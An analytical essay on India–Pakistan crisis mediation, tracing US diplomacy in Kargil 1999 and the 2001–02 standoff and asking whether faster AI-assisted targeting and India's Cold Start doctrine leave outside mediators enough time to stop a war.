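# Whether outside mediators can still halt an India–Pakistan crisis as AI speeds up war

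## What mediators do in India–Pakistan crises, and what AI speeds up

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir, a region on their northern border, since the partition of British India created the two states in 1947. Each claims all of Kashmir but governs only part of it, and a military boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year their soldiers were fighting in Kashmir's Kargil district, and the two countries have come close to a larger war several times since. Foreign governments, above all the United States, have helped to end most of these crises by carrying messages, applying pressure and offering each side incentives to stop.

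Mediation takes time because a mediator has to learn that a strike is coming, reach the people who can call it off, and persuade both sides at once. Armies are acquiring artificial intelligence (AI) that sorts surveillance data and proposes targets, which could shorten the time between strikes. If that time becomes short enough, a phone call that would have worked in an earlier crisis would come too late.

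### How a crisis usually runs

Most crises since 1998 have started with militants killing people in India or in the part of Kashmir that India governs. India blames Pakistan, or groups that it accuses Pakistan of sheltering, and threatens force. Pakistan denies involvement, calls for an investigation and promises to hit back if India strikes. Foreign capitals then urge both to hold off. (Kargil ran differently: Pakistan set it off by occupying ground on India's side of the Line of Control.)

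Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count six militarised crises between the 1998 tests and May 2025. India mobilised in 2001–02 without attacking, and it did not strike after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. In 2016 it claimed a commando raid across the Line of Control, in 2019 it bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory, and in 2025 it fired missiles at targets across Pakistan. Nuclear threats became rarer over this period. Yusuf and Zeb write that neither country has kept its nuclear weapons ready for immediate use, so either government would have to take several preparatory steps first. They find no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any crisis they studied. The steps matter to a mediator because they take time and an outside intelligence service may spot them.

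### Why the rivals address Washington

Cold War theorists modelled a nuclear crisis as a contest between two governments, each trying to look resolute without stumbling into war. Yusuf, in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018), argued that this model does not fit regional nuclear powers, because stronger states are watching and can help or hurt either side. He calls his alternative brokered bargaining, a three-way contest in which each rival tries to influence both the other and the third party, while the third party tries to influence both rivals. The third party cannot tolerate the risk of nuclear war, and neither rival can let the third party turn against it. So each rival wants to look dangerous enough to bring Washington in but reasonable enough to keep its sympathy.

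According to a review of the book in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, a rival keeps raising the risk of war while it expects to gain more from doing so than from the third party's good opinion, and backs down when it expects to gain less. The 2001–02 standoff shows both behaviors. India threatened war partly to make the United States put pressure on Pakistan. Pakistan pointed out that its troops facing India could not help the American campaign in Afghanistan, then cracked down on some militant groups when the United States asked.

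Outside mediators can give India and Pakistan things the two cannot supply themselves, often information. According to Yusuf, American satellite images in 2001–02 showed Indian forces in war-fighting positions, which set off the burst of diplomacy that reportedly held India back. In the same standoff, the United States vouched for Pakistan's promise to curb militants, so India did not have to take Pakistan's word for it. Leaders also need a way to stop without looking beaten. In 2019 Pakistan released a captured Indian pilot, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the release at home as a victory. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British security think tank BASIC, lists face-saving narratives and the "outsourcing" of escalation control among four mechanisms that have let such crises wind down. Mediators can also use threats, and American travel warnings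 in 2002 cost the Indian economy heavily.

All this depends on conditions that may not last. In *A New Look at Crisis Management in South Asia*, Yusuf listed four: the United States was eager to lead, other powers did not compete with it, everyone put de-escalation ahead of their other interests, and Washington had working channels to both capitals. According to the South Asian Voices review, the theory may not hold once American power or interest declines, and it does not fit the 2016 raid, since India spoke to outsiders only afterwards. The raid is weak evidence either way, because Pakistan denied that it had happened and so had nothing to avenge, which left a mediator little to do.

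A statement meant to reassure Washington may sound like a threat in Islamabad, which Yusuf calls the multiple-audience problem. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) gives an example from 8 May 2025. India struck Pakistani air-defence sites and described the strikes as a reply to a Pakistani drone attack, in the same domain and at the same intensity. But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so its people saw the strikes as a new Indian attack. Mediators can sometimes clear up such confusion, though it took them hours to expose a hoax telephone call in 2008.

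### Does the prospect of rescue invite risk?

Critics argue that reliable outside mediation makes it safer to start a crisis. *Outsourcing Escalation Control*, a South Asian Voices essay from about 2013, models this concern as a simple game. Two nuclear states, A and B, are heading into a crisis and can only guess how likely it is that a third party, C, is determined to stop it. A determined C offers to mediate. If A and B refuse and escalate, C adds a concession, then doubles it if they refuse again, and so on until they accept, so A and B gain by holding out. An indifferent C offers nothing, which leaves A and B in a game of chicken where both do better by not escalating. The essay concludes that India and Pakistan have left their escalation control to the United States and would be more careful without it.

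There is a gap in the game: going up a rung costs the players nothing on the way to the better offer. Suppose that each extra round carries a chance q of a war that would cost a player L. Refusing f in the hope of 2f then pays only if

q < f / (2f + L).

If the harm from war would be a thousand times the value of the concession, q has to be below about one in a thousand. The objection therefore applies only where leaders believe that one more round is almost perfectly safe. Some may believe this, since the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* reports that officials in both countries often express confidence that they can control escalation.

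Yusuf does not deny the problem. He holds that a false expectation of outside support helped to tempt Pakistan into Kargil, and that a similar mistake encouraged India's brinkmanship in 2001–02. But he argues that staying away is not a realistic option for outsiders. They turn up uninvited because they fear a nuclear war that nobody intends, he told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in *Brokering peace between Pakistan and India*. A government with that fear would struggle to make a believable threat to stay away. The two rivals, he adds in his 2018 essay, "have never terminated a serious crisis on their own." Mediators can also use threats instead of rewards. Over Kargil, the United States threatened Pakistan with isolation and economic harm until it withdrew.

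The May 2025 crisis partly tested whether expecting American intervention encourages India and Pakistan to take risks. After militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April, President Donald Trump said the two countries would work it out for themselves. On 5 May, Yusuf (2025), in *Has the U.S. Prevented Another India-Pakistan War?*, suggested that this detachment had weakened India's resolve to use force. India struck two days later. By the summer, in *Brokered Bargaining in Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf thought the same detachment had given India room to act. (He was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so his accounts of Indian motives call for some care.) American detachment did not produce caution, which counts against that idea. The test isn't clean, though, because India may have expected Washington to intervene eventually, as it did. Bhardwaj (2025), in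 *The United States' Role in the Recent India-Pakistan Crisis*, thinks the early indifference let the fighting escalate and the later intervention taught both sides that the Americans will step in if a crisis becomes dangerous enough.

Another form of the objection, which is harder to answer, comes from a separate South Asian Voices review of Yusuf's book. It argues that uninvited mediators lead the two governments to undervalue direct channels. During Kargil, a private line between the governments broke down just as the United States was assuring India that Pakistan would withdraw, and many in Pakistan blame that assurance for the breakdown. This is a good reason to build direct channels between crises, but a much weaker reason for mediators to stay out once missiles are being fired.

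### India's bilateral rule

India's official policy limits what a mediator can do. Since the 1972 Simla Agreement, which followed the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, India has insisted on settling their disputes bilaterally. In practice, according to Clary, it has often accepted temporary American help in a crisis, including in 1990, 1999 and 2001–02, while refusing any outside role on Kashmir itself. It also plays down that help. India's foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that no third party had been involved in the truce of May 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune (2025). American officials give a very different account, and the record of calls supports at least their claim that they were carrying messages.

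A mediator who wants India to agree therefore has to let it say that nobody mediated. On 10 May 2025 the Indian foreign minister reportedly told the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, that any proposal had to come through the hotline between the two armies' Directors General of Military Operations, a requirement that adds a step to mediation.

### What AI speeds up

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means finding and watching targets with satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. It produces far more images and signals than people can review. AI targeting software sorts this material, picks out likely targets and matches them to available weapons, usually for a human to approve. ISR and AI targeting both feed the military decision cycle, in which a force observes, interprets what it sees, decides, acts, and observes again to learn what its action did.

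In a strike on an air-defence radar, sensors pick up its signal, analysts confirm what it is and where, planners choose a weapon and a route, a commander approves, the weapon flies, and a later image shows whether it hit. AI mostly speeds up the middle steps, the sorting and matching that would otherwise occupy many staff. It does little to shorten the flight, and missiles already cross between India and Pakistan in minutes. It cannot make a prime minister decide faster either, but having a list of vetted targets ready shortens the time between the decision and the strike, and makes another wave available as soon as someone wants one.

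Faster damage checks, the last step in the chain, could make a mediator's job harder. Clary points out that Pakistan's leaders seem to have agreed to stop on 10 May before they could have known much about what their missiles had hit, and they may have believed they had struck back hard enough. Most of the missiles had probably missed or been shot down by Indian defences. If the leaders had learned this from software within the hour, they might have been less ready to stop.

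AI would further shorten the time for decisions in an India–Pakistan war, which is already shrinking for other reasons. Yusuf expects drones and standoff strikes, which are launched from outside the other side's airspace, to leave less time for decisions in the next war. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn* quotes Elizabeth Threlkeld, a Stimson Center analyst, who foresees "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains".

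### The time-to-halt sum

Whether mediators can keep up comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. One is the time to halt:

time to halt = noticing the danger + deciding to step in + reaching the people who command + getting matching promises + passing orders down

The other is the mediation window, the time left before the next strike that would make a halt much harder. Mediation can stop that strike only if the sum is shorter than the window and both governments are willing to stop.

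Clary's timings for May 2025 illustrate the comparison. Vice President JD Vance called Modi at about 9:30 pm Indian time on 9 May, after new intelligence had alarmed Washington. About five and a half hours later, India hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, the city where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. The two Directors General agreed a ceasefire at 3:30 pm, eighteen hours after Vance's call. The mediation came too late to stop that night's strikes but in time to head off any that might have followed. The eighteen hours also exclude the slowest step, which was deciding to intervene. On 8 May, the day after India's first strikes, Vance was still calling the conflict "none of our business."

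The steps can overlap, so their sum is better treated as an upper limit. On 10 May Pakistan's Director General was already trying the hotline at 9:15 am, while the diplomats were still at work. A government can also lengthen the window by choosing to wait, as Pakistan did in 2019 when it delayed its response until daylight. AI might shorten the first step if it helps American analysts notice preparations sooner.

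Mediators can work in two intervals. The first runs from the militant attack to the first military reply across the border, which took twelve days in 2019 and fifteen in 2025. The second runs from that reply to the ceasefire, and in 2025 it lasted four days. In the first interval, mediators can send envoys, press Pakistan for arrests and give India a reason to hold back. India did not strike after the Mumbai attacks. Politics seems to set much of the length of this interval, and faster targeting would shorten only the part spent preparing the strike. Once the fighting starts, mediators have only the time between one round and the next, which AI targeting can shorten most directly.

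## Kargil, 1999: weeks of pressure and a summit in Washington

In the Kargil war, mediators had weeks to work. Over the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the season, as both armies often did. According to Peter Lavoy's encyclopedia entry *Kargil Conflict, The*, they held about 130 posts by the end of April, though their army had probably planned to take only about two dozen. Some of the posts overlooked the important Indian highway between Srinagar and Leh. Pakistan needed to hold them until snow closed the passes the next winter, when it could dig in and in effect move the line.

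In late April the intruders ambushed an Indian patrol. The Indian army thought they were Kashmiri militants and took several weeks to realise that they were trained Pakistani troops. The dates below come from Lavoy's entry, the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1999) and *Back from nuclear brink* (2004) by Talbott, then the US deputy secretary of state. India never struck across the Line of Control, so its first air strikes are the closest marker for the start of the fighting interval.

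| Date in 1999 | Event | Days after the first air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | India discovers the intruders | About four weeks before |
| 26 May | Indian air strikes begin | 0 |
| First week of June | President Bill Clinton writes to both prime ministers | 6–12 |
| 13 June | India captures a point on the Tololing Ridge, its first success | 18 |
| 14–15 June | Clinton telephones both prime ministers | 19–20 |
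| Late June | General Anthony Zinni carries a warning to Pakistan | About 30 |
| 4 July | Clinton meets Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, at Blair House | 39 |
| 11 July | The two Directors General of Military Operations meet and agree a withdrawal timetable | 46 |
| 26 July | India declares the heights clear | 61 |

### Why the fighting left time

The Pakistani soldiers held peaks 4,000 to 5,500 metres high, and Indian infantry had to climb towards them under fire. Many Indian troops had not adjusted to the altitude and lacked mountain equipment. For weeks they could not see who was shooting at them. Capturing one point on the Tololing Ridge took nearly three weeks. Today's drones, with software to sort their images, would probably have found the posts sooner and shortened the month between discovery and air strikes, but they would have helped less with the climb.

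India also chose a slow way to fight. Lavoy (2009) writes in *Why Kargil did not produce general war* that India attacked the intruders fiercely but did not hit Pakistani territory or Pakistani positions across the Line of Control. This restraint made the war harder for the Indian infantry, but it meant Pakistan had no strike on its own soil to avenge. Pakistan was also claiming that only Kashmiri militants were fighting, so it could not openly retaliate for attacks on its soldiers. Kargil therefore mostly lacked the pressure of later crises, in which each side had to answer the other's last strike.

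The battlefield was also small, at most 1,000 square kilometres. The intrusion ran for about 100 kilometres along the line and was 7 to 10 kilometres deep. Another chapter in the same book, *Militants in the Kargil conflict* (2010), puts the intruding force at 3,000 to 4,000 men, mostly with small arms. Both governments deliberately confined the combat to this stretch and used a small share of their forces, according to John Gill's *Military operations in the Kargil conflict* (2009).

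Still, the time for mediation was limited. India was moving troops to war positions along the international border and sending parts of its fleet to the North Arabian Sea. By Lavoy's account, Indian troops came within days of opening another front across the Line of Control, which might have set off a large conventional war. American officials feared this move because it would let India fight on easier ground.

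### Pressure before the summit

Pakistan's planners expected foreign intervention to help them. Days after the air strikes began, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, warned that his country could use "any weapon" to defend its territory. Lavoy reads this as an attempt to bring in outsiders early enough to freeze the fighting while Pakistan still held the posts. Pakistan was seeking the kind of third party Yusuf describes in brokered bargaining, but the attempt failed because Washington's first demand was that Pakistan withdraw.

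American officials had been making that demand since May. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called Sharif and India's foreign minister, Jaswant Singh. Zinni, who led the US military's Central Command, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf. They told Pakistan to withdraw and urged India not to widen the war, the historian Srinath Raghavan writes in *Nawaz Sharif's pleas and Bill Clinton's intervention in the Kargil War*. When private messages failed, Washington announced that Pakistani soldiers were among the intruders. In letters in early June, Clinton made withdrawal a condition of any American involvement.

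In late June Clinton sent Zinni to warn Sharif and Musharraf in person that India would cross the Line of Control if Pakistan did not pull back. Raghavan writes that the Pakistanis claimed to be unfazed. Washington then threatened to hold up a $100 million loan from the International Monetary Fund that Pakistan badly needed. Zinni won no public concession, but within about ten days Sharif asked Clinton to step in. The warning, the loan threat and the losses on the ridges came close together, so it is hard to say how much Zinni's mission contributed.

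### What Clinton offered and refused

Sharif called Clinton on 2 July, and Clinton told him that Pakistan had to withdraw immediately and unconditionally. The next day Sharif said he was flying to Washington. Clinton warned him not to come unless he was ready to announce a withdrawal, and Sharif replied only that he was on his way. Clinton also invited India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who declined, according to UPI's *Vajpayee declines Clinton invitation* (1999).

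Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, took notes when the two leaders met without their other aides. He described the meeting in a 2002 paper, *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, from which Dawn published long extracts. The Americans had prepared two press statements in advance, one praising Sharif for restoring the Line of Control and the other blaming Pakistan for the crisis. The Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar, picked Sharif up from the airport and had promised Riedel that he would press him on the drive.

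Clinton refused nearly everything Sharif wanted. He would not mediate on Kashmir or back a ceasefire before the withdrawal. Sharif offered to withdraw if India would commit to settling Kashmir within a fixed period, and Clinton answered that no Indian prime minister should accept such a deal. Sharif twice asked for Riedel to leave the room, and Clinton refused. Clinton threatened to release the hostile statement that night, with added passages on Pakistan's support for terrorism in Afghanistan and India.

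After about ninety minutes they took a break, and Clinton telephoned Vajpayee to say that he was holding firm. Vajpayee said little and promised nothing. Clinton then showed Sharif a milder statement, and Sharif asked to add only that Clinton would take a "personal interest" in reviving the India–Pakistan talks begun at Lahore that February, once Pakistan had restored the line. Clinton agreed, according to extracts from Riedel's paper in a Times of India report by Rajghatta (2002). Once the troops had left, Clinton also pressed India for a ceasefire in the Kargil sector.

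Riedel and Talbott both recalled a sentence in which Sharif agreed to take "concrete and immediate steps" to restore the line. The published text, Clinton's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), lacks the word "immediate" and does not specify who will take the steps. Reporters pressed American officials for a date that afternoon and got none. The vagueness probably suited Sharif, since the Americans wanted to give him enough cover to go home and issue the order. It also left the two armies to work out the timetable.

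### The nuclear intelligence

Riedel wrote that on 3 July American intelligence found "disturbing evidence" that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. He advised Clinton to raise this only when Sharif was away from his aides, especially Ahmad, whom Riedel thought was close to Pakistani military intelligence. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was preparing nuclear-tipped missiles. Sharif replied that India was probably doing the same. He later denied having ordered any preparations and said that he feared for his life at home.

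Lavoy reports that most observers discount the claim. Pakistani officials have consistently denied it, and no other evidence has confirmed it. Some observers suggest that Pakistan moved nuclear-capable missiles out of storage to protect them, and that analysts mistook this for preparation to fire. India's army chief said in 2001 that Pakistan had activated a nuclear missile base, which supports the claim. Talbott also remembers alarming reports that night, but he and Riedel served the same president and presumably relied on the same intelligence, so their accounts are not independent. The study by Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence of such steps, but it begins with the 2001–02 standoff, so it does not cover 1999.

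Riedel also made a stronger claim at a Brookings (2013) event, where he said the president's intelligence briefing had described Pakistan as arming its nuclear weapons for use, not just preparing them for possible deployment. Some Pakistani newspapers suggested instead that the Americans had invented the threat to force a withdrawal. Riedel insists the fear was real, and Clinton's anger in both men's accounts is consistent with that. The intelligence did not bring about the summit, because Sharif had asked for Clinton's help and Clinton had set his terms before the reports came in.

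### What ended the war

Clinton later claimed that he, not the Indian forces, had helped to clear the Kargil heights, according to Dawn's *Clinton calls Vajpayee* (2004). According to the historian Taylor Branch, who recorded Clinton's recollections during his presidency, the Indians believed they were winning and "saw nothing to mediate" (quoted by Rediff, 2013). A commentary published by Harvard's Belfer Center argues instead that Pakistan's diplomatic failure cancelled its battlefield gains.

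American terms barely changed between early June and 4 July, so they alone cannot explain why Sharif resisted for a month and then gave in. But after Tololing, India recaptured a significant part of the lost ground by the first week of July. Sharif was also growing desperate as he saw how isolated Pakistan was, Riedel writes, and the loan was at risk. Indian gains therefore seem to be a large part of why American pressure worked when it did.

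But Pakistan still held posts on 4 July. At the pace of the earlier assaults, India might have needed many more weeks to retake them and become more tempted to open the second front. Instead, Pakistan agreed on 11 July to start leaving at once. In Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton*, India's deputy chief of mission in Washington in 1999 praises the Indian campaign but calls Sharif's agreement "an important reason" why the war ended. That judgement carries some weight because an Indian diplomat had little motive to exaggerate the American role.

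The most likely explanation is that Indian infantry made Pakistan's position hard to sustain, and that Washington got Pakistan to withdraw sooner than fighting alone would have. Clinton suspected that Sharif had come partly to use American pressure as cover for ordering his army to withdraw. Musharraf still overthrew him on 12 October.

### The time to halt

Counting from the first air strikes, the steps of the sum look like this:

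| Step | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | American officials were already alarmed in May | 0 |
| Deciding to step in | Clinton took it up himself in the first week of June | 6–12 |
| Reaching the people who command | Telephone calls to Sharif and Musharraf | Under 1 |
| Getting matching promises | From Clinton's letters to the joint statement | 27–33 |
| Passing orders down | From the statement to the military chiefs' meeting on 11 July | 7 |
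| Total | | 46 |

The second step is the least certain, because Albright and others were working on the crisis before Clinton was. Talbott writes that Clinton turned to South Asia just as the war over Kosovo was ending, so the delay was partly because he was busy. Pakistan's commanders were easy to reach, but Riedel was unsure whether Sharif or Musharraf was in charge.

Persuading Pakistan took most of the 46 days. India only had to keep its forces on its own side of the line, and because it did so throughout the fighting, Washington could wait. Once Sharif was ready to deal, the bargaining took two days, including about three hours at Blair House. Better communications would have done little to shorten the month before that, because Sharif was already hearing the American terms and rejecting them.

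The last step also took longer than the seven-day figure suggests. Pakistan agreed to finish withdrawing by 16 July, and the two sides later moved the date to 18 July. Pakistanis say their troops suffered heavy casualties throughout the month despite the agreement. Indians reply that they used force only against troops who resisted or posts that Pakistan still held after the deadline. India did not declare the heights clear until 26 July, fifteen days after the two officers met.

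## The 2001–2002 standoff, and India's plan to strike before mediators arrive

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen drove a car disguised as an official vehicle into the grounds of India's parliament and fought the guards for half an hour. Twelve people died, including the attackers. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group. Prime Minister Vajpayee ordered the armed forces to mobilise for war, and Pakistan mobilised in reply. Nearly a million soldiers faced each other for the next ten months, and India came close to attacking in January and again in May and June 2002.

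Polly Nayak and Michael Krepon wrote the main account of the American diplomacy, *US Crisis Management in South Asia's Twin Peaks Crisis* (2006). Krepon writes in *Terrorism in India* that they interviewed two dozen Bush administration officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell and his deputy, Richard Armitage. For *To the Brink* (2008), Stolar interviewed senior Indians, including two members of the cabinet committee responsible for security. The Indians were recalling events from four years earlier, the committee members had sworn an oath of secrecy, and their accounts conflict.

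### Three weeks to the border

India's strike corps, the large armoured formations that would lead an offensive, were based far from the border in peacetime. India announced that its deployment was complete around 2 January, about three weeks after the attack, and a senior officer then in Punjab told Stolar that his forces were fully prepared by 6 January. Pakistan's formations are based closer to the border, so Pakistan finished mobilising first, according to Yusuf and Zeb. Indian officers, however, remember Pakistani troops laying rocks in place of mines until real ones arrived. Both accounts may be right, because Pakistan also had to bring back two corps from the Afghan border, where they were supporting the American hunt for al-Qaeda.

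Diplomats were active during these weeks. India demanded that Pakistan close the offices of two militant groups, freeze their money and detain their leaders. On 21 December it recalled its High Commissioner from Islamabad, which neither country had done since the 1971 war. Powell was in touch with both governments and said publicly on 23 December that India would not attack. At a regional summit in Kathmandu in early January, Musharraf, by now Pakistan's president, walked over and shook Vajpayee's hand. Their aides then talked for half an hour without making progress.

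The American ambassador in Islamabad learned that Musharraf was planning a speech, and Washington sent Musharraf detailed advice on what to put in it. Nayak and Krepon describe American officials at this stage as "grasping at straws". Armitage told India's ambassador that India would be very pleased with the speech. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, told Stolar that the Americans had asked India, two or three days before the speech, to be patient.

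On 12 January Musharraf promised on live television to act against any Pakistani involved in terrorism. Mishra said the cabinet committee had unanimously decided to cross the border but postponed the attack because of the speech. The officer in Punjab remembered 11 January as the planned date. If both memories are accurate, the American request reached New Delhi only a day or two before the attack was due.

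Other Indian leaders remember the danger differently. Mishra spoke of "a full scale war", while Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, said there was no risk even of crossing the Line of Control. Vikram Sood, who ran India's external intelligence agency, thought a short, limited war was possible and did not know whether any ministers were considering a larger one. Several officers describe real preparations, and Yusuf and Zeb mention a commando operation that India planned for January and then called off. The evidence that India was ready to attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it had made a final decision to attack. American officials had to judge India's intentions when its own leaders may not have agreed on them.

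### The second peak

On 14 May 2002 three men disguised as Indian soldiers attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu. About thirty people died, including soldiers' wives and children. Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for "a decisive battle". Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. Musharraf said that no sane person could think of nuclear war, but his ambassadors in Washington and at the United Nations pointed out that Pakistan had never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

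Indian troops had been in position since January, and the country's top defence official told a magazine that they could strike at three hours' notice, though his ministry disowned the interview. Pakistan, however, had used those months to strengthen its defences. The Indian army chief, General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, later said that his objectives were "more achievable in January" and became less so each month. An officer posted in Rajasthan estimated that the army would have needed 10 to 20 more days of fighting in June than in January. He assumed that international pressure would soon force India to stop, but thought that in January it would still have had time to win a crushing victory. The slow start had therefore hurt India by giving diplomats time to intervene and Pakistan time to dig in.

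| Date | Event | Days since the attack that began each peak |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2001 | Gunmen attack India's parliament | 0 |
| 21 December | India recalls its High Commissioner | 8 |
| 6 January 2002 | Indian forces in Punjab are ready | 24 |
| 12 January | Musharraf's first speech | 30 |
| 14 May | Gunmen attack the camp at Kaluchak | 0 |
| 27 May | Musharraf's second speech | 13 |
| About 1 June | The United States urges Americans to leave India | 18 |
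| 6–7 June | Armitage visits Islamabad and New Delhi | 23–24 |
| About 10 June | India takes its first steps to stand down | 27 |
| October | India begins pulling its troops back | About 5 months |

In a speech on 27 May, Musharraf repeated his promise to stop the export of terrorism. Mishra told Stolar that the speech stopped India from attacking "for the second time". But the next day Singh called it "disappointing and dangerous". Mishra and Singh were sending the outside world opposite messages, perhaps without knowing it.

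India and Pakistan had almost no direct contact. Their military hotline was not in use, according to Yusuf and Zeb. At a summit in Kazakhstan in early June, Vajpayee refused to meet Musharraf, so Russian President Vladimir Putin met each of them separately. Other governments telephoned or sent ministers. Yusuf and Zeb note that all of them, including China, supported the American effort instead of running rival ones, which made the mediators' job simpler.

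Pakistan meanwhile cut the power at night in parts of Kashmir, saying it feared air raids. Sood thought the blackouts were largely a show to get Washington to restrain India. But Lieutenant General Ved Patankar, who commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, called the fear justified, because Indian aircraft would have attacked bridges around Muzaffarabad, the main city on Pakistan's side. Mediators could not safely dismiss the blackouts, even if Pakistan partly intended them as a show.

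### The promise Armitage carried

Armitage met Musharraf in Islamabad on 6 June for nearly two hours. According to Nayak and Krepon, he believed Musharraf had pledged, and then reconfirmed, that he would permanently end militants' infiltration into Indian Kashmir. Armitage and Musharraf discussed making the pledge public but apparently did not settle who would hear it. The next day Armitage relayed it to Vajpayee, Mishra and other ministers in New Delhi, announced it to reporters and asked India to take steps in return. Within about three days India had ordered warships home from the waters off Pakistan, reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft and begun appointing a new High Commissioner.

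Indian officials give Armitage little credit. Sood barely remembered the visit, Singh remarked that many people claim credit once a crisis eases, and Mishra thought the crisis had ended with the speech of 27 May. Patankar lent Mishra's view some support when he later told the American ambassador that infiltration had dropped after the speech. But India took no comparable steps in the eleven days between the speech and Armitage's arrival. Most likely, the speech made India less inclined to attack and Armitage gave it an occasion to stand down. Each side had a reason to tell the story its own way, because India officially rejects mediation and American officials were describing their own success.

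American assurances were also becoming less convincing. In January, Armitage's message had given India's ambassador the impression that Washington would serve as "a guarantor for Musharraf's promises". In June, after the Kaluchak attack, Armitage was by Mishra's account far more cautious in private than in front of reporters. He told the Indians what Pakistan was promising and left them to decide what to do about it. When a promise fails, a mediator who vouched for it loses some credibility and may have less to offer in the next crisis.

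The armies stayed at the border for months after the visit. India called its October pull-back a "strategic relocation". Pakistan had cracked down on some militant groups, but India had not obtained the permanent end to militancy it had demanded. Mishra argued that the peace process that began in 2003 could only have come after both countries had gone to the brink.

### Travel warnings as pressure

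Around 1 June the US State Department urged Americans visiting India for business or tourism to leave at once. Such warnings are meant to protect travellers, but companies and tourists also take them as a sign that a well-informed government expects trouble. The resulting economic damage, described earlier, made it costly for India to continue the standoff without any American official having to threaten it openly. According to a South Asian Voices review of Yusuf's book, the United States had not planned this effect in 2002, but after the Mumbai attacks six years later, it and Britain deliberately used travel warnings to restrain India.

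India had partly brought the warning on itself. Its ambassador in Washington, Lalit Mansingh, told Stolar that he had worked hard to persuade the Americans that India would act without hesitation. He then complained that the Americans had misread India's intentions, and called the travel warning an "important miscalculation". A government that wants Washington to fear a war, so that it will pressure a rival, cannot easily stop American officials from acting on that fear in ways that hurt the government's own economy.

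It is harder to tell whether the warning changed India's course. None of the officials Stolar interviewed said it had changed a decision, and if Mishra was right, India had already chosen to wait when the warning came out.

### Cold Start

In April 2004 the Indian army announced a new way of fighting Pakistan, which soon became known as Cold Start. The army wanted a way to use its greater conventional strength to respond to militant attacks. Walter Ladwig's *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?*, in the journal International Security, is the standard account. In *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy*, Ladwig (2008) calls the plan a break with the mainly defensive approach India had taken since independence.

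Instead of waiting for the strike corps to assemble, the army would send smaller forces across the border at short notice. These integrated battle groups would combine tanks, infantry and artillery and work with the air force. *The Indian Army's Land Warfare Doctrine* (2020), a Pakistani analysis, puts the reaction time at 72 to 96 hours after a militant attack. According to French (2016), the groups would seize a strip of Pakistani land to bargain with after the war, without going far enough to provoke a nuclear response. The Diplomat's *Be Prepared for an India-Pakistan Limited War* (2018) describes the plan as an attempt to do this before international pressure could stop them.

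The Pakistani analysis traces Cold Start to the failure of Operation Parakram, the Indian name for the 2001–02 mobilisation. Ahmed, in *India's Limited War Doctrine*, says India developed its ideas about limited war earlier, after Kargil. The two explanations are compatible, because Kargil had shown that two nuclear-armed countries could fight a limited war, and Parakram then showed that India took too long to start one.

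Four days after the attack on parliament, Pakistan had condemned it but had not met India's demands. Musharraf gave his first speech 30 days after that attack and his second 13 days after the one at Kaluchak. Armitage reached New Delhi 24 days after Kaluchak. An army that kept to the Cold Start timetable would have crossed the border before either speech or Armitage's arrival. Mediators would have had to rely on telephone calls, with little to offer India beyond a request to wait.

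India wanted to have troops on Pakistani soil when the diplomats arrived, much as Pakistan had hoped to be holding the Kargil posts. It did not need to keep mediators out altogether, because captured land is useful as a bargaining chip only if negotiations follow, and outsiders would probably be involved in those.

A government may choose speed partly to escape mediation. India's army was planning for this in 2004, long before it could have relied on AI to find targets, though AI targeting could make such a plan easier to carry out. Anyone proposing to slow down military software would therefore have to persuade commanders who believe that delay helps the enemy and gives diplomats time to intervene.

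The 2002 crisis only partly supports the idea that slow mobilisation was India's problem. The idea fits January, when three weeks of troop movements gave Washington time to shape Musharraf's speech. But in May and June, India waited more than three weeks even though its forces were already at the border. Mishra told Stolar that the leadership was reluctant to go to war and used every opportunity to postpone it, so faster battle groups would not have removed the main cause of that delay.

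### Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons

In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told visiting Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. Yusuf and Zeb read the list as partly reassuring, because the conditions were so extreme.

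Cold Start was designed to avoid meeting those conditions. A few battle groups holding a narrow strip of land would not have conquered a large part of Pakistan, so India might not have believed a threat to destroy its cities in reply. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a truck-launched missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant to carry a nuclear weapon small enough to use against the invading troops. It first tested the missile in April 2011.

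A weapon with so short a range has to be near the fighting to be useful, and a fast invasion gives Pakistan little time to move it there. Commanders would have to send it forward early, where its crews might lose contact with headquarters or see Indian troops approaching. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* warns that it may be extremely difficult to set up a command system that rules out an accidental or unauthorised launch. Ladwig had also warned that Cold Start could provoke or escalate a crisis, even though the army intended to keep the war limited.

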